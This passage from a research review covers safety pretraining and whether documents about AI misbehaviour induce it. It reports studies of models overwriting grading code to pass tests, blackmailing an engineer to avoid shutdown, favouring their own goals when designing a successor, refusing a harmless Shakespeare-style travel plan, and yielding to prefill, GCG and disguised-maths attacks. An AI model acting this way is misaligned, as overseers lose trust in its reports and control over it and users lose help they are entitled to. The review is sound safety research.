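In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with other changes at a larger scale, in models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. They scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 as educational material that explains why the subject is sensitive. The researchers turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. Finally, they scattered a special tag across 5% of the token positions in the harmful passages.

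Ordinary safety training left every version complying with almost no harmful requests, so the researchers compared them after further fine-tuning on school maths problems, which are harmless but tend to weaken refusals. They measured each model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it complied with.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
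| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus harm tags, with a search that avoids them | About 8% |

Only the first two rows compare filtering with exposure to unedited text, and exposure does five points better. The rest of the improvement comes from adding text that also contains warnings, refusals and reasons. A model could learn to refuse from those without gaining a better representation of harm, so the table is weaker evidence for exposure than it appears from the total improvement.

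Using the tags requires changing how the model generates text. At every step, the program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the harm tag. The tag serves as a warning signal for the program rather than an instruction to the model. When the researchers introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%, so labelling early made a large difference, as it had for Korbak and colleagues.

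It is less clear when to introduce such text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same materials after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, using only safe text before that. A fourth model, trained on safe text throughout, was the least safe of the base models. With ordinary generation, the base models were safest when the materials were introduced at 20% or 60%. With the search that avoids the tag, starting at 0% was best, and probes also separated harmful from safe text most cleanly in the models trained on the tags from the earliest point. Starting later also reduced the total amount of rewritten text, but safety did not consistently increase with that amount.

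In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied the last 500 million tokens of pretraining across copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model. One copy got harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those answers, which is closer to a failure description than anything in the other experiments. After identical fine-tuning, this copy refused harmful requests no more often than one that had finished on web text. Ordinary preference training then cut the web-text copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the critique-trained copy's by 24.0.

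Prose about norms and how AI models should behave gave little or no such protection. The critiques also helped only when they came after the other text. Testing a model right after fine-tuning could therefore miss the effect completely. The effect is modest, though, and a 24-point drop in refusal is still large.

### Safety judgments inside the text

The harm tags in Safety Pretraining appear at random places, sometimes before the harmful words they refer to. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces Safety Reflection Pretraining, which divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words and adds a label directly after each one. A small classifier chooses the label, which is either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. The document ends at the first unsafe label. Because the model learns to predict these labels along with the text, it learns to label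 its own writing every hundred words or so and to stop if the label is "unsafe".

The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned them on example answers, with or without verdicts in the same format. In one test, the attacker wrote the first few characters of a compliant answer and the model continued it. Another language model judged how often the continuations complied.

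| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in fine-tuning | Unsafe compliance when the attacker starts the answer | Unsafe compliance under GCG (AdvBench requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Labelling only in pretraining had no effect on the first attack, and the result against the second was much worse. Most of the benefit came from fine-tuning, but adding labels in pretraining cut the remaining failures by roughly half or more. With the pretraining labels, the model also recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that saw labels only in fine-tuning, although it raised slightly more false alarms.

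The pretraining labels did help before fine-tuning. The base model trained with them completed 2.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 9.9% for one trained without them. Fine-tuning in another format seems to have stopped what the model had learned from affecting its behaviour. Developers who label pretraining text therefore have to keep using the labels afterwards, as conditional training does with its "good" marker and Safety Pretraining does with its tag-avoiding search.

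More frequent verdicts also worked better. In smaller models, the unsafe compliance rate under the first attack was 21% with a verdict every 100 words and 39% with one every 300 words. The method's main weakness is further training by someone else. Fine-tuning on harmful data raised unsafe compliance to 79.5%, but to only 7% when the developer controlled the training and could mix in a few examples with verdicts.

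Over-refusal differed between the two methods. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that looked harmful. But when Li, Tang and colleagues tested the released model on everyday requests, it was helpful on 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for their standard model and 96.0% for the one with regular verdicts. The released model refused to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, on the grounds that this would be culturally inappropriate.

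### Does this apply to accident reports?

Almost all of these experiments measured what models write, and none measured what agents do. A more basic difference is that a 4chan post demonstrates a failure, because the words themselves are harmful, while an accident report usually describes harmful events in sober prose. A model that learns to imitate 4chan posts will write abuse, whereas one that learns to imitate accident reports will write accident reports.

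This makes it hard to say what a label on a report should mean. If a developer marks the invented post-mortem as "bad" and later generates text with the "good" marker, conditional training should make the model less likely to write post-mortems, and perhaps less likely to mention hazards at all. Nothing in the objective makes it less likely to delete a database. It would make more sense to label the log of the run, with "bad" before the deletion commands and "good" before a check of the database's name. But then the scoring program would need information about which database the agent was connected to.

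The scoring programs in these studies rate how toxic or unsafe a text is, not whether it could help prevent another accident. A toxicity classifier would presumably rate every post-mortem as harmless. The broader rubric in Safety Pretraining gives 3 points out of 5 for a brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crimes. A report on a workplace assault would therefore count as moderately unsafe, while the report on the lost customer orders would probably score 0.

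Rewriting harmful text might also do damage. The rewriting instructions in Safety Pretraining asked for scripts, textbook chapters and conversations suited to middle-school pupils, with every sentence safe when read on its own. That could work for an account of a historical atrocity. But a report on a cleaner who mixed two products is useful because it names the products, and a rewrite that follows those instructions might remove the names.

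In the closest test so far, Li, Tang and colleagues invented a world of drugs and effects, called MedSafetyWorld, and trained small models on text about it. They counted sentences that went from a drug to a harmful effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", as safe, because a patient may need to ask about side effects. They counted sentences that went from a harmful effect to a drug that causes it as unsafe, because a poisoner could use them to choose a drug. Accident reports mostly have the first form, since they describe an action and then the harm that followed.

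Removing only the unsafe sentences did not keep the models safe. A model trained on the remaining text correctly answered 30.6% of the poisoner's questions when the attacker started its reply, and 43.2% after some harmless further training. It had worked out the harmful direction from the safe one. Rewriting the unsafe sentences with a warning was worse, at 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of that loss was unavoidable because some legitimate questions were about side effects, which this model had never read about. Putting regular verdicts in the text resulted in figures of 7.6% and 2.2%, with accuracy at 75.0%.

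This suggests that deleting accident reports would be a poor way to make a model safe. A model that has never read what happens when test and production share credentials has less information to draw on when a developer asks whether a clean-up is risky. The attack in MedSafetyWorld is also less of a worry for most accidents, since the agent in the post-mortem caused the damage unintentionally. However, the experiment tested whether models would answer questions, and a model that can name a side effect may still fail to check for it before acting.

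Quantity is another obstacle. At 10% of the mixture, the 4chan text came to roughly two billion tokens, while a thousand accident reports make about one million. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the protection fell to almost nothing when the critiques amounted to a few hundredths of a percent of the training that preceded them. A thousand reports would be a far smaller share of a modern pretraining run. To have a comparable chance of working, they would have to be added in a later, shorter stage or in many rewritten versions.

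Of the labelling methods, regular verdicts look the easiest to adapt to agents, because they train a model to stop and judge. Each verdict comes after the segment it judges, which still lets a chatbot's operator withhold a bad paragraph from the user. But an agent's command could empty a database before the verdict appears, so an agent would need the verdict after it has written the command and before the software runs it.

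## Do documents about AI misbehaviour teach the misbehaviour?

Reports about AI agents raise a problem that reports about cranes or medicines do not, because a model trained on them may later work as an agent itself. The invented post-mortem contains the words "it skipped that check". A developer would like the model to learn that skipping the check lost a company nine hours of orders. But those words are also evidence of how AI agents behave, and a model that has learned to expect agents to skip checks might skip them too.

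This is a different worry from imitation, because the model would have to turn a claim about AI systems into conduct of its own.

### From a claim to conduct

Models can, to some extent, learn a behaviour from documents that describe it. This is a form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model's output depends on information from its training documents that is not in its input. Suppose a developer trains a model on articles about a fictional chatbot that always answers in rhyme, then gives it the chatbot's name and a question about tax. If the model replies in rhyme, it has used a fact from the articles that was not in the prompt.

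A model trained on stories in which AI assistants cheat may learn to expect cheating from AI assistants in general, because that expectation helps it predict the next sentence. When a developer later prompts the model to write as an AI assistant, it may draw on the same expectation. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it writes as an assistant. In this literature, misaligned behaviour is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers or users intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The misalignment is self-fulfilling if gloomy writing about AI causes it.

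In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published an early test, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by altering a test so that broken code passes. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two collections of documents about fictional worlds. In one world, Claude hacks whenever it can, and in the other it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but don't demonstrate it, so a model can't learn it from them by copying. The first collection had 149.9 million tokens and the second 92.3 million, and words related to reward hacking were about equally frequent in both. The researchers then trained base models further on one collection or the other, using next-token prediction, a procedure known as synthetic document fine-tuning.

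The main test used tasks that tempt a model to cheat a little, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with reported faults. A base model from Anthropic's Haiku line hacked in 4.1% of responses before this training. The rate rose to 7.2% after training on documents in which Claude hacks and fell to 2.9% after training on documents in which it doesn't. For the largest of the other models, the rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% with the second. However, one model showed no increase and another no decrease, and the criteria were loose enough that a harmless response could count as a hack.

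Flagrant cheating was much rarer. After light training that rewarded only the format of its answers, the Haiku model tried to overwrite the function that graded its code in 0.09% of cases if it had been trained on the documents saying that Claude hacks, compared with 0.02% if it had been trained on neither collection. More realistic post-training cut this rate to zero or nearly zero. It also removed the increase in deceptive behaviour, except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning under one form of reinforcement learning. Milder kinds of reward hacking remained slightly more common, though some of the increases were too small to distinguish from noise.

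The documents may still affect a model that behaves well after post-training. In a further experiment, after post-training had suppressed nearly all of the models' reasoning about reward, the researchers trained them in an environment that rewarded hacks. All the models hacked more, but those trained earlier on documents about a reward-seeking Claude reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

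These documents were more extreme than any incident report, which describes what one agent did on one occasion. They made sweeping claims about one named model, and the researchers added them all at the end of pretraining.

### Good and bad examples in pretraining

Tice and colleagues ran the larger experiment, training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of midtraining data. They varied only the material about AI. The first model got the ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out writing about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, removing 9.3% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the misaligned action in the third model's documents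 and the aligned action in the fourth's. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures, textbook chapters and science fiction.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each puts an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offers two actions, one misaligned but useful to an AI with aims of its own. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. They generated none for the other 1,503, drawn from textbook material, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

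| Material about AI in the training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The rise in bad answers from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that documents about misbehaviour teach it. A model guessing between the two options would choose the bad one half the time, so on average the extra documents removed a slight preference for the good answer without creating a clear preference for the bad one. They had no effect on the held-out questions. The ordinary text may already have contained so much writing about dangerous AI that a further 1% added little.

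Filtering had a larger effect, which suggests that existing writing about AI does lead base models to make worse choices. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing, so we can't attribute the improvement to the loss of bad examples alone. The documents on aligned AI helped far more than filtering did, and they helped just as much on questions they didn't cover.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly in 9% of cases and the unfiltered baseline in 34%. Surprisingly, the model given documents on misaligned AI chose badly less often than the baseline after post-training, with or without that instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the behaviour may make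 it easier for post-training to target, as with the toxic text from 4chan.

When the documents on misaligned AI came only near the end of base-model training, the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training. Adding the good examples late also worked. After post-training, a model that had seen them throughout base-model training chose badly in 13.2% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a model that had seen about a tenth as many, right at the end. The good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

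Each model came from a single training run, and the tests used choices between two written options, which is very different from taking actions. The models were too weak for a realistic test with tools.

### The bad option, considered and rejected

In many of the helpful documents, an AI system considers the misaligned action and decides against it, and the text explains why. The harmful documents instead give reasons for rejecting the aligned action. Both collections therefore mentioned the bad option, but they differed in which action the AI chose and why. This suggests that a developer doesn't need to hide dangerous options from a model. It doesn't show that mentioning them helps, because the researchers didn't train a model on documents in which the bad option never came up.

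There is better evidence that the reasons matter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant that resisted a similar temptation. The model's average rate of misaligned action over three such tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. The best version of a second set of transcripts, in which the assistant made the same final decision but also discussed its values and obligations, reduced the rate to about 3%. These were chat transcripts rather than documents, but the result is consistent with what *Alignment Pretraining* found with documents.

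An ordinary post-mortem has the opposite structure, since the agent takes the bad option and the reasons against it come afterwards from somebody else. A version modelled on the helpful documents might run:

> A developer asked a coding agent to clear the test database. The agent connected with the credentials in the project's configuration file. The address in that file could be wrong, and lost customer orders might be impossible to restore, so the agent checked the name of the connected database before deleting anything. It saw that the database was production and asked the developer what to do.

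The rewritten story didn't happen. Presenting it as fact would give the model a false record of how agents behave, which could be a problem if a user asks it how far to trust an agent. A developer can instead label the story as a description of what a careful agent would do, or look for real near misses in which an agent stopped in time. Using near misses would be more honest, but they seldom reach the news.

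### Does it reach what agents do?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a stronger model. The base model was about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering, without any safety training.

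On the two-option questions, the copies ranked as expected, with smaller gaps and much higher scores than in the original study. The ranking did not hold on other tests. In chat, both copies trained on documents about AI behaved at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the copy trained on documents about aligned AI. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on agent tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks.

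OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation for the cases in which documents on misbehaviour worked better. They suggest that either kind of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that reinforcement learning then teaches good behaviour more efficiently. This would fit the odd post-training result in Alignment Pretraining. They also suggest that documents about AI safety may help a model recognise safety tests, in which case it might behave better only when tested.

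Anthropic got a more favourable result from different documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave admirably and the narration explains why. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories related to blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

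The two companies' results are compatible. OpenAI used short scenarios with one decision each, followed by reasoning training that didn't reinforce them. Anthropic described a whole character, and its later training rewarded the same character. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 fell back on expectations from pretraining because its safety training consisted mostly of chat and left gaps where the model had to act. If so, documents about AI matter most in situations that post-training doesn't cover, which are likely to include unusual accidents.

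### What later examples can undo

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, built an artificial task to test how easily later training overrides what a model learned from documents. The model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter with seven clauses about fairness and qualifications or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew, so the examples didn't show which one mattered.

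When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, and then on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So documents can determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of effect, with identical fine-tuning leading to different values depending on the documents that came before it.

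Then the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time, though it could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. The reverse also worked, though less completely. Making 2% of the other copy's examples favour the charter cut its profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

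The second result is mildly reassuring about incident reports, because a modest number of good demonstrations may remove a bad habit that a model picks up from documents. The first result is discouraging for anyone hoping that post-mortems will teach caution. In most database work, an agent that deletes at once and one that checks the name first both finish the job, but the one that skips the check finishes sooner. If a small share of the post-training examples favours speed, it could cancel whatever the post-mortems taught.

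Documents also worked poorly for rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's clauses out of the examples. Reading about the charter raised compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The gain shrank when they replaced the documents' worked cases of the two clauses with the same amount of general description. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less and less as fine-tuning went on. The researchers ran most conditions only once, and the tasks are simple. Still, a post-mortem that describes exactly what an agent should have typed is probably more useful than one that concludes agents should be more careful.

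Rewards can override documents just as examples can. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, a constitution of five rules. They then rewarded it for breaking the rule against causing harm whenever a harmful request was disguised as a maths problem. Halfway through this training, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a copy without the constitution. By the end, there was almost no difference between the two rates. The model with the constitution now reasoned before 92% of its harmful answers that its rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the copy.

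Explaining the constitution's rules made little difference here, which seems to contradict Anthropic's finding about reasons. But the explanations in this study derived every rule, including the rule against harm, from loyalty to the United States, and the study tested whether the model would keep following the rules when rewarded for breaking them. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their method would stop a model from learning to hack in an environment that encourages it.

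### Inoculation

Developers sometimes can't avoid training on bad behaviour, for instance because flawed tests reward cheating and nobody has found all the flaws. Models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without mentioning it, may start to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Inoculation is meant to limit how far training on one bad behaviour spreads to others. In the usual form, inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training telling the model that hacking the tests is acceptable here, then leaves it out when people use the model. The model still learns to hack. The usual explanation is that the instruction accounts for the hacking, so training is less likely to make the model dishonest in general.

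If an instruction can do this, documents might be able to do it in advance. For *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) produced roughly 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that present reward hacking as a welcome way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents, then rewarded it for solving 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so hacking was the way to pass. Judged by its answers, the model had accepted the idea. It praised reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks.

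It nevertheless became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. The researchers measured misalignment by combining automated audits with two scenarios, one in which the model could blackmail someone and one in which it could frame a colleague. Higher scores are worse. After learning to hack, runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

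The documents could create a new association, however. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents at this scale can link two ideas that had little to do with each other, but can't break a link made in pretraining, such as the one between cheating and general bad character. They tested only one model and one training environment, and more documents or better ones might have a larger effect.

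To check whether post-mortems have worked, a developer could train a model on them and ask it whether agents should verify a database's name before deleting anything. A correct answer would show that the model knows the lesson, but the model might not act on it. The reward-hacking model also gave the intended answers, and further training moved it in the opposite direction.

Documents about AI misbehaviour did better when they confined it to a special context. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model to mark a "quarantine" mode. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave in quarantine mode, with notes from fictional researchers explaining that the same systems behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous medical,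 financial and sporting advice, with the marker in the instructions, and tested it without the marker.

The model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model trained without the documents or the marker. Its average misalignment rate on six broader tests was 17%, compared with 41%. Documents about AI misconduct therefore made a model safer, because they tied the misconduct to a context that the developer controls. The approach resembles the "bad" marker in conditional training, with an explanation added. But it is fragile, since the results didn't carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and instructions similar to those used in training could bring the bad behaviour back without the marker. Ordinary inoculation prompting was simpler and reduced risky advice further.

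An incident report isn't inoculation in this sense, because nobody permitted the agent to destroy the customer orders. If every post-mortem began with a marker, the model might also limit both the behaviour and the lesson to contexts where the marker appears.

### What to keep in a report about an AI system

One response is to discard accounts of failure by the assistant itself. Khursheed and colleagues had a judge model screen their synthetic documents before training. It rejected any document in which the assistant broke a rule of its constitution, even if the writer called this a failure or a vulnerability. It allowed hypothetical violations and descriptions of what the assistant should avoid. Such a filter would accept "an agent that skips this check may delete production data" but reject an invented post-mortem that named the assistant as having skipped the check, if the check was one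 of its rules.

The filter was a design choice, and the researchers didn't test it by training a second model on the unfiltered documents. The reward-hacking documents are some reason to filter, since sweeping claims about Claude did change behaviour. But in OpenAI's results, documents about misaligned AI did no measurable harm outside the two-option questions and sometimes helped. The filter also removes every record of the assistant's real mistakes, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a model to learn from accidents.

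The effect may also depend on whose failure the report describes. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The model's expectations about AI systems in general are apparently partly separate from its expectations about its own character. A post-mortem that names the product and version that failed might therefore do less damage than one about "AI agents", but none of these studies compared the two.

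Another approach keeps the harmful text and adds a response to it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, including every document that a classifier rated as harmful. A language model wrote the comments from the standpoint of an assistant with a given constitution. Each comment appears at a random point and responds only to the text before it, so it can't rely on how the document ends. In the post-mortem, a comment just before the deletion might be "I would read the database's name first, because this address could be wrong."

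In a model with 3 billion parameters, including comments throughout pretraining improved choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. Introducing the same comments only at the end did not, although it made the model at least as resistant to harmful requests as including them throughout. The best timing remains unclear, because Alignment Pretraining found instead that late documents work almost as well as early ones. The benefits also shrank when the example answers in post-training didn't express the same character as the comments, much as safety labels stopped working when developers dropped them after pretraining.

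*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more structured version. A base model wrote a document for each of many harmless and harmful requests, with separate fields for the goal, the relevant knowledge, the constraints, the possible consequences and the best feasible path. Training on these documents, together with reasoning and answers in chat form, cut the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter model complied with harmful requests from 25.4% to 4.9%. The model kept most of this improvement through later training on general data alone. The fields resemble those of a well-organised accident record, with the consequences next to a safe way to proceed. However, the chat examples must account for part of the gain, and the tests covered harmful requests, not the actions of an agent.

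Most real collections of reports are too small to have either the good or the bad effects. The experiments used between 14 million tokens of documents, in one of Anthropic's trials with stories, and 5.5 billion, in Alignment Pretraining, while a thousand reports come to about one million. But a developer who wants the model to learn the lesson may use a model to write a hundred versions of each report, which would bring the total to 100 million tokens. In the reward-hacking experiment, most of the change in behaviour had appeared after 59 million. The model would then read about the same agent and database a hundred times, so it matters much more whether the agent skips the check each time or reads the name.

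## Can a model be trained to make a recorded mistake less likely?

The next-token loss raises the probability of the text a model trains on, so it can discourage a mistake only indirectly. A developer who has the bad output itself can train against it directly by penalizing the model for giving it a high probability. The best-known penalty is the unlikelihood loss. It had mixed results in pretraining, but most work on it concerns fine-tuning, when the model can already write.

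### The unlikelihood loss

A language model first computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a recorded mistake contains a bad token $b$, and the model gives it probability $p$ at that point in the text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, defined the unlikelihood loss for this token as

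$$L = -\log(1-p)$$

This is close to zero when $p$ is small and grows without limit as $p$ approaches one. The derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ is $1/(1-p)$. The softmax makes $p$ change at a rate of $p(1-p)$ with the bad token's own score, and at a rate of $-pq$ with the score of another token that has probability $q$. Multiplying gives the derivatives with respect to the scores:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_b} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = -\frac{p\,q}{1-p}$$

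Training moves each score opposite to its derivative, so the bad token's score falls in proportion to $p$ and every other token's score rises. The scores of the most likely other tokens rise most. Developers normally add the ordinary loss on good text so that the model also learns what to write.

A simpler idea is to reverse the ordinary loss and minimise $\log p$. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) does this with malicious replies. The derivatives are then $1-p$ for the bad token and $-q$ for the others, so this loss pushes hardest when $p$ is near 0, while the previous loss pushes hardest when $p$ is near 1.

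| Probability of the bad token | Downward push, unlikelihood loss | Downward push, reversed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As the token becomes less likely, the unlikelihood loss pushes its probability down more weakly, while the reversed loss pushes harder. The reversed loss also never reaches a minimum, because $\log p$ has no lower limit.

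Welleck and colleagues tried to stop models from repeating themselves by penalising tokens that belonged to repeated phrases. The penalty reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44.2% to 5.8% when the model always chose the most probable next word, compared with 0.6% in human text. Repetition is a favourable case for this method because most alternatives to a repeated word are harmless.

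### Where the probability goes

The alternatives to a harmful word may be harmful too. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to a harmful word, 0.3 to a harmful synonym and 0.1 to a safe word. One step of size 1 on the logits with the unlikelihood loss lowers the harmful word's logit by 0.6, but raises the synonym's by 0.45 and the safe word's by only 0.15.

| | Harmful word | Harmful synonym | Safe word |
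|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After one step | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| After seven steps | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

In the first step, the probability of the recorded harmful word falls by 24 percentage points, and its harmful synonym gains 21 of them. The total probability of a harmful word therefore falls only from 90% to 87%, and after seven steps it is back at 90%. A developer who checked only the recorded word would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

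Switching to the reversed loss doesn't solve this. It multiplies the unlikelihood loss's derivatives by $(1-p)/p$, the same factor for every token, so it moves the scores in the same direction by a different amount. The same is true of any penalty that depends only on $p$. To favour the safe word over the synonym, the training signal has to contain information about one of them.

The reversed loss also has a side effect when the bad token is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which probability moves from the less likely outputs to the most likely one. The less likely the penalised output was, the more probability moves. For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39, and the first is penalised. One reversed step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.002, 0.65 and 0.34. The third token loses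 almost five percentage points even though it wasn't penalised, while the first loses less than one. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences.

This is a problem when training on accidents, because the model may rarely take the disastrous action. The unlikelihood loss would then barely change the action's probability, and the reversed loss could disturb the model's other choices. The recorded failure may also come from an older model, and a newer one may already be unlikely to repeat it.

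The three-word example exaggerates the problem because it assumes training can change each score separately. In a real model, the same weights help produce every score, so penalizing one harmful sentence can also make similar ones less likely. He and Glass measured this in small dialogue models. They listed 500 malicious sentences, then searched for inputs that would lead a model to give each sentence at least as high a probability per word as it gave ordinary replies. In a model trained on telephone conversations, the search succeeded for 27.8% of the list and for 27.6% of a second list of similar sentences.

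After the model trained against the first list, the figures were 3.8% for that list and 13.4% for the second. The penalty carried over to sentences the model had not trained on, but much less strongly. When the researchers added 2,000 machine-written paraphrases to the first list, the figure for the second fell to 2.6%. This is a good reason for a developer with a single recorded failure to write many variants of it before training.

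Moving probability to the model's next choice can also be useful, if that choice is good. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems by penalising wrong answers and never rewarding right ones. One model, Qwen3-4B, then solved 94.0% of the test problems at the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after a standard method that used both penalties and rewards. But this model could already solve 94.5% of them when allowed to reason at length first. The researchers conclude that the penalty refines what a model knows and doesn't introduce new behaviour. The penalty alone would not be enough for an agent whose next choice is also to delete the database.

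### Penalising words only where they are wrong

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) showed that the penalty can depend on context, since the same words may be fine in one place and wrong in another. To stop chatbots from contradicting themselves, the researchers penalised about 110,000 contradictory replies in their training data and applied the ordinary loss to a larger number of consistent or neutral ones.

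They then tested the model on pairs of replies to a statement, one neutral and one contradictory. The share of pairs in which the model gave the neutral reply the higher probability rose from 18% to 78%. In a more realistic test with whole conversations as context, it rose from 36.8% to 69.8%. General dialogue ability hardly suffered. Perplexity, which is higher the less probable a model finds a text, rose from 11.4 to 11.9 on ordinary conversations.

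In one example, a speaker says they do not like running, and the perplexity of the reply "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9. When the speaker had instead said they like running, the perplexity of the same reply fell from 26.2 to 3.1. The model had learned to make a sentence less likely in one context and more likely in another, as an agent would have to do with deletion commands. It could do so because the text before the reply distinguished the two cases and the training data included both.

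### Contrasting the bad token with another one

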